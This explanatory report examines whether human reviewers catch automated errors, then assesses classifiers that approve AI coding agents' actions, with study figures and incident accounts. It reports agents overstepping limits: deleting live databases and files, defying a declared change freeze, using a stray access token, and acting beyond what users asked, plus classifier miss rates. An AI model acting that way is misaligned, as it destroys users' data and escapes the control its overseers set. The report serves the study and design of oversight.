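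Training in AI use doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating a chatbot's answers. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

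That difference is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three with faulty advice, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on each of those. Doctors in both groups were free to ignore the chatbot, though about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The model is now old, but that matters little because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. Because every doctor had access to ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether they would have done better without it.

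In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, medical experts estimated whether cancer cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Switching corrected a wrong judgement 29 times and made a right one wrong 38 times, so nine more assessments were wrong after the advice than before it. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

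Whether a reviewer helps also depends on the type of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to recognise. Most participants (79%) also rejected a correct suggestion that looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction.

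These reviewers still raised accuracy to about 67%, from the 43% that accepting every suggestion would have given, because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. If 95% of the suggestions had been right, reviewers who caught two-thirds of the errors would have improved accuracy only if they rejected fewer than 4% of the correct suggestions.

The high share of wrong suggestions also helps explain why people who distrusted AI were more accurate in the experiment. They rejected more suggestions, both right and wrong, which helps when most are wrong but might not when most are right. Beck and colleagues also made some participants type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. The extra work led them to let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions and were slightly more accurate overall, at 68% compared with 66%. A bonus for the most accurate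 10% made no clear difference.

Some reviewers are better than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice less often than members of the public did. A more worrying result comes from *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), an online experiment with 292 people. Participants were more willing to use an algorithm's predictions if they could adjust them, but they were less likely to intervene when the predictions were at their worst. Letting them make adjustments lowered the accuracy of the final decisions.

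### A trial in which people used an algorithm well

The best evidence that people and an algorithm can work well together comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five workers decide which reported families to investigate. An algorithm used the family's past records to give each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The researchers chose at random which households' scores the teams could see.

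The trial covered 4,681 children. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among the children whose scores the teams could see, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations, but this difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

The teams considered both the score and the caller's report when deciding which children to investigate. The algorithm did not use what the caller had reported that day. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, for example, even if the family has no record and the child's score is low. A family with a long record may get a high score even when the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse. The teams' notes suggest that the score drew their attention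 to what had changed in a family since earlier reports.

This trial added an algorithm to human decisions, so it doesn't directly show what happens when an organisation adds people to an automatic system. The law didn't allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated that group's results using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Teams with the score still did slightly better than the algorithm alone under realistic assumptions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

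### What a reviewer needs

The child-protection teams had time to discuss each case, information that the algorithm lacked, and full authority to disagree with it, but many reviewers have none of these.

Whether reviewers would have enough time is the easiest thing to check. If a proper review takes three minutes, 10,000 decisions a day need 500 hours of work, or more than 60 full-time staff. With 10 staff, each review can last only about 29 seconds. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes that social media moderators often have to judge a post within seconds.

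Reviewers also need information beyond the system's own data, as the Michigan cases showed. An explanation from the system does not necessarily help. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

Reviewers may also have authority on paper that they can't use. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally change the result, but they had heavy workloads, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. The EDPS says that in Australia's Robodebt scheme, targets for the number of debt notices led many employees to process notices without proper review.

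Reviewers who feel free to disagree may still share their employer's aims. In a European Commission experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, participants were no more likely to follow an AI's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

Finally, errors must be common enough to keep a reviewer alert. If a system makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions and a reviewer sees 200 a day, a mistake comes up about once every 50 working days. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. People who approve an AI agent's commands all day may also see long runs of harmless ones.

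To keep screeners attentive, airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable times and tell the screeners whether they caught them. An office could plant wrong decisions among the cases its reviewers check, provided it removes them before they take effect. The planted cases would also measure the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 60 of 100, the true share is probably between 50% and 70%.

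### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Governments often require human oversight without checking whether it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, official guidelines and other documents. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies make flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use.

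For the first claim, Green relies mainly on studies of people working with algorithms. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from algorithmic advice, typically to detain people the algorithm had recommended for release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training reduced people's tendency to defer to machines but did not eliminate it. Green also cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine.

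The second claim is about who gets the blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies that supplied the system blamed the officers. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the suppliers had far more control than the officers over whether the police used it.

Green finds the same problem in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the COMPAS score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that the score is useless if it changes no sentences, and that if it does change them, the court should have asked whether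 it was good enough to do so.

Green would instead require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing and obtain public approval before using it. The justification would have to include evidence that any planned human oversight works. If officials trust an algorithm only because staff will often overrule it, they should improve it or stop using it.

The evidence for Green's first claim is strong on average but has exceptions. Green acknowledges one, a study in which child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that some judges outperform algorithmic recommendations, apparently by using additional information. Also, in many of the studies, a departure from the algorithm counts as a mistake if it makes a prediction less accurate, but a judge may have good reasons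 for a decision that are unrelated to predicted risk.

### Designing the reviewer's job

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree that regulators often add people to automated systems carelessly. Those regulators assume that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both, a mistake the paper calls the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Crootof and colleagues want regulators to decide what the person is for, then regulate the person and machine as one system, as regulators already do for railways and nuclear reactors. The paper takes no position on whether decisions should be delegated to machines.

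Besides correcting errors, a human reviewer may keep a service going when the machine fails, give reasons for a decision, treat the people affected with dignity, take responsibility, or deliberately slow the process down. The calculation at the start of this section does not measure the value of these other roles. A benefits officer who explains correct decisions to claimants may be worth having even if the officer never changes a decision, but the organisation should not then count that officer as protection against errors.

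The EDPS says that human oversight should not compensate for a bad system. It suggests having a second person check important decisions, showing reviewers examples of the system's failures during training, and having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. Green also considers this last measure promising, but the pathologists made their own estimates first and still lost more from the AI's advice than they gained. It also requires reviewers to do the whole task by hand, which removes most of the labour saving.

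Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that a reviewer who can only stop the machine or let it proceed is especially prone to fatigue and to trusting the machine too much. They favour having the person contribute at several points. A route planner, for example, could ask the driver about priorities as it plans, instead of presenting one finished route to accept or reject. This suits planning and diagnosis, where there is time for an exchange. In an emergency, a simple stop control may be better, as long as stopping is safe.

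Green's proposal is compatible with these designs, because an agency could design the reviewer's job well and still have to show that it works. Manheim and Homewood likewise say that effective human control requires deliberate design and a substantive argument that the system achieves it.

### Two overrides, one wrong and one right

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened and stuck, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. The Kemeny Commission found in its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* that the operators then cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The water level fell below the top of the core for long periods, and the core was severely damaged.

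The operators had the time and authority to intervene, but their information was misleading. A light on the control panel showed that the valve no longer had electric power, and they assumed it had closed. They had also learned to keep the water in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, at a specified level, and they feared that the pumps were filling the system completely. They should have realised from the falling pressure that water was escaping, but they did not, and the valve leaked for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

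The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been "a relatively insignificant incident" if the operators had left the pumps on. But it did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause, because so much else had contributed to the operators' confusion. Pumping in too little water destroyed the core, which was worse than the problem too much water would have caused. Operators should therefore need stronger evidence to stop emergency cooling than to leave it running.

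The day before the Lion Air crash in 2018, another crew flew the same Boeing 737 MAX from Bali to Jakarta with the same faulty vane, and overrode MCAS after it repeatedly pushed the nose down. Indonesia's transport safety committee reported in 2019 that the captain compared his instruments with the others and concluded that his own were wrong. He then cut the electric power to the tail's motor, and the crew adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely.

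These pilots did not know that MCAS existed, but they could see and feel that the tail was moving the wrong way. They also had a second set of instruments to check against, and the switches stopped the movement whatever its cause. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, had no direct indication of the valve's position. The captain's maintenance report did not mention that he had used the switches to cut the power, so the next crew took off without knowing how the earlier flight had been saved. Operators should record every override, including successful ones, because each may point to a fault that is still there.

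### Choosing which decisions to review

An organisation can measure c and r by testing its reviewers, under normal time pressure, on cases with known answers. The test has to include correct decisions as well as wrong ones, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

Even if reviewing every decision would add errors, reviewing some may still help. Suppose a system gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and 50 of those errors are among the 500 decisions it is least confident about. The reviewer from the first table, who corrects 60% of wrong decisions and reverses 4% of right ones, would have the following effect.

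| What the reviewer checks | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions reversed | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| **All 10,000 decisions** | 60 | 396 | 436 |
| **The 500 least certain** | 30 | 18 | 88 |

Selective review helps here because 10% of the uncertain decisions are wrong, which is above the reviewer's break-even point. But uncertain cases are often hard for people too. If the reviewer reversed 10% of the correct decisions in these cases, review would leave 115 wrong decisions instead of 88. The organisation should therefore test its reviewers on the kind of case it plans to send them.

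Some systems, such as Michigan's fraud software, give no useful measure of confidence. An agency using one could instead select cases for human review by facts that make an error more likely, such as a claimant who never replied or the use of averaged wages. Where the law gives people a right to human review, the agency must still provide it for the cases it did not select.

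## Letting software approve an AI agent's actions

Companies that use AI agents also have to decide whether a person should check each action before it is carried out. Many now leave this check to an approval classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks what the agent proposes. Coding agents are the best-documented case. The user describes a task, such as fixing a fault in an app, and the agent's AI model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The agent also includes a program that performs the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next step. A long task can take hundreds of steps, and the agent often has the user's access to files and networks.

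Some of those steps go further than the user asked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. In one, a user told an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computer cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured how often agents overreach on harmless tasks, using 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four products. On the same tasks, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overreached in 17.1% of runs when the instructions didn't specify what it was allowed to touch, and in none when they did. The researchers built the scenarios to test for overreach, so the rate in ordinary work may be quite different. But the comparison suggests that clear instructions reduce overreach, and that a test with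 unusually clear instructions will make an agent look safer than it is.

### From clicking on each command to a classifier

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users approved 93% of these requests in the company's March 2026 figures and 97% in its August figures. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate is not a failure in itself, but many people had stopped checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point turned the requests off or told the program to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off, so many users would realistically have had no check at all without a classifier.

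Anthropic introduced auto mode, which uses a classifier, in March 2026. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the company's individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan. The program takes each proposed action through these steps:

| Step | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed rules** | Actions that the user or employer has listed in advance | Allowed, refused or sent to the user |
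| **Low-risk actions** | Reading files, and most edits inside the project folder | Allowed |
| **Fast check** | Nearly everything else | The classifier answers yes or no, and leans towards blocking |
| **Careful check** | Actions that the fast check flagged | The classifier reasons through the case and makes the final decision |

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. This makes the check more independent, but not fully independent, because the agent and the classifier are both Claude models and may misread a vague request in the same way.

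The default rules block four broad groups of actions:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation
- weakening security, for example by turning off logging
- relying on code or services that the user has given no reason to trust
- skipping reviews or changing systems that other people share

Asking an agent to do one thing does not give it permission to do something similar. For example, a request to tidy up some files does not authorise it to delete a batch of them.

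When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. If the classifier returns no decision, the program does not run the action, which is usually the safe outcome. An unattended run has no user to ask, and in March Anthropic said such a run would end when it reached either limit. Under the current documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working, so the limits no longer stop unattended runs.

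OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its Codex agent in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits which files and networks it can reach, and a separate agent reviews requests to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In a separate test, the reviewing agent refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach.

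### What the March 2026 results showed

Anthropic first tested its classifier on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions. The classifier needlessly blocked 0.4% of them, or about 40. The company also tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The classifier missed 17% of these, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

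Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on those cases. Anthropic also used these 52 actions to tune the fast check and choose what information the classifier receives. Results on cases used for tuning tend to be better than results on new ones.

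The two checks strike different balances between missed and needless blocks.

| | Safe actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast check alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| **Fast check, then careful check** | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, adding the careful check avoids about 800 needless blocks but lets through about one more dangerous action. This is worthwhile only if a missed dangerous action does less than 800 times as much harm as a needless block, which usually just makes the agent try once more. Losing a company's customer records is certainly worse than 800 extra attempts, but losing a few temporary files hardly is. Whether to add the careful check therefore depends on what the agent can access. It also depends on the users, since some would turn off a check that interrupted them 800 times.

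In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Changing its instructions to prevent this did more harm than good. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had been running agents without any checks, but arguably worse for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully.

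### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and the classifier. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment. They knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

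The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to complete the table of their decisions.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Asking these testers to check the commands that the classifier allowed would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

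Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a natural explanation for the decline, but testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, unless the researchers randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

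### How far the comparison can be trusted

Anthropic sells Claude Code, commissioned the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the study, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that the testers were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own customer records are at stake has more reason to read a command than someone paid to complete an exercise. But even if real developers caught five times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only 68%, which would not close the gap. The earlier experiments with radiologists and other experts also make it plausible that people miss many of a machine's errors, even in work they take seriously.

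The 89% figure also has limits. Anthropic does not say how many different commands the researchers used. If they showed the same 20 to everyone, the result would be weak evidence about other commands, however many people took part. The comparison also included no safe commands, so it measured how many dangerous commands each side caught but not how often each refused harmless ones. The 0.4% figure from March suggests that the classifier does not simply block everything, but Anthropic has changed it since then.

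Miss rates in outside tests vary widely with the material, from 7% on attacks that Apollo Research wrote for Anthropic to 81% on the deliberately ambiguous tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026).

An industrial interlock that missed 11% of demands would fall just short of the lowest safety integrity level. The programmer Simon Willison makes a similar point about the 11% that the classifier misses in his comment on the study, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

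People seem to pay more attention when the decision is larger. Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task before starting, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve single actions. Many rejected plans are probably unhelpful rather than dangerous, so the 39% does not measure how many dangers people catch. But the difference suggests that a team with limited time for review should spend it on plans.

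### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model assessed how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, scored 7 out of 10 for severity. Unrequested harm scoring 7 or higher occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions in which people approved the actions, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

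Unlike the study of testers, this evidence comes from real work, but flagged sessions are not a random sample. If the safety systems had flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automatic ones, serious harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones. Auto mode would then have been slightly worse overall, despite its lower rate of harm among flagged sessions. Anthropic has not published the totals needed to rule this out.

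Users also choose their mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action himself when the agent is changing live systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious damage. But an agent in auto mode works about nine times longer between interruptions, so a session may contain more actions that could go wrong. A fair test would assign the mode at random for similar tasks and count the harm in every session.

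### Agents that damaged live systems

In December 2025, an agent contributed to an outage at Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes by itself and that it chose to "delete and recreate" a system that customers used. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It says the event affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and resulted from access controls that someone had set wrongly. In both accounts, the agent had more access than it should have had. The newspaper also reported that Amazon began requiring a colleague to review such changes only after the outage.

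In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running an Anthropic model, so the incident is not evidence about auto mode. It was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the developer's computer. The token gave access to everything in the company's account at its hosting provider, Railway. The agent deleted the database with one request, and the backups seemed to be gone too. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that, according to the founder, the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours.

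Railway recovered the data. Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the backups had only looked unavailable. The company also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Customers who deleted a database through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion by a program took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions by programs. The company now delays the deletion of backups too.

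On July 19, 2026, the project director of the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru, asked Claude Code to clear some temporary files. A mistake in the agent's command made it delete far more, including files on the computer's other drives. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a blog account that draws on the director's own public report, says that the agent twice tried to stop the deletion and that the safety check blocked both attempts. The director shut the system down by hand after about four minutes. The society lost roughly 15% of its records, including the only photographs of some sites, and could not recover them. It has since spent about $18,000 on new storage and offline backups.

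If that account is right, the classifier made both kinds of error within minutes, and the needless blocks did damage. Anthropic reasons that after a needless block, the agent only has to try again. That is true for most actions, but not for one that would stop harm already under way, because the harm continues while the action is blocked.

### Limits that do not depend on the classifier

The most reliable way to stop an agent from deleting a live database is to give it no means of doing so. An agent that only needs to read the database can have a read-only credential, and one that needs to test changes can work on a copy. Then, even if the classifier approves the wrong command, the live database will refuse it. Checking the access an agent was deliberately given is not enough, as the PocketOS token shows, because the agent may also find passwords and tokens left on the same computer.

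A sandbox restricts what an agent's commands can do on a computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes one for Claude Code that lets commands write only in the project folder and denies them network access by default. It reduced requests for approval by 84%, because actions inside the sandbox can do less harm. People who cannot read computer commands cannot judge these requests, so they need firmer limits. For them, Anthropic built a product that runs the agent's commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user has chosen. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine, and the user can let the agent change files in a folder without letting it delete them.

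A classifier does not replace these limits. OpenAI's documentation describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because it changes only the reviewer and leaves the sandbox as it was.

An instruction to the agent is much weaker than a limit on its access. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although the user had declared a freeze on all changes. The freeze evidently did not remove the agent's ability to make changes. Claude Code's classifier treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block, but the instruction can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends deny rules, which apply in every mode, for anything that must never happen. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use such rules to forbid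 the most dangerous deletion commands. An engineer at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, which cannot be taken back once sent.

Backups limit the damage from a wrong deletion only if the agent lacks permission to delete them and someone has tried restoring them. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television series from a production server. The backup system had failed, so the editors had to recut the season from the raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

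A person also needs a way to stop the agent without going through the agent or its classifier. At the Mythic Society, that meant shutting down the whole environment. For an agent that works on remote systems, it may mean cancelling the agent's credentials, because closing the program may not stop a job the agent has already started on those systems.

Even with a good stop button, a person may react too slowly. A developer claimed in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. At that rate, about 470 files a second, someone who took 30 seconds to stop it would lose about 14,000 files. An automatic limit that paused the agent after 100 deletions would act in about a fifth of a second. Like the limit that Knight Capital lacked, it has to run outside the program it restrains.

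These limits need testing too. Anthropic found that the standard isolation software in its products had worked, while parts it built itself had failed. A team can test its own limits by running the worst command the agent could propose on a copy of the system, as if the classifier had approved it. The team learns more from this test than from a trial period without damage, since by the 3/n rule 200 such sessions show only that the risk is probably below 1.5% per session.
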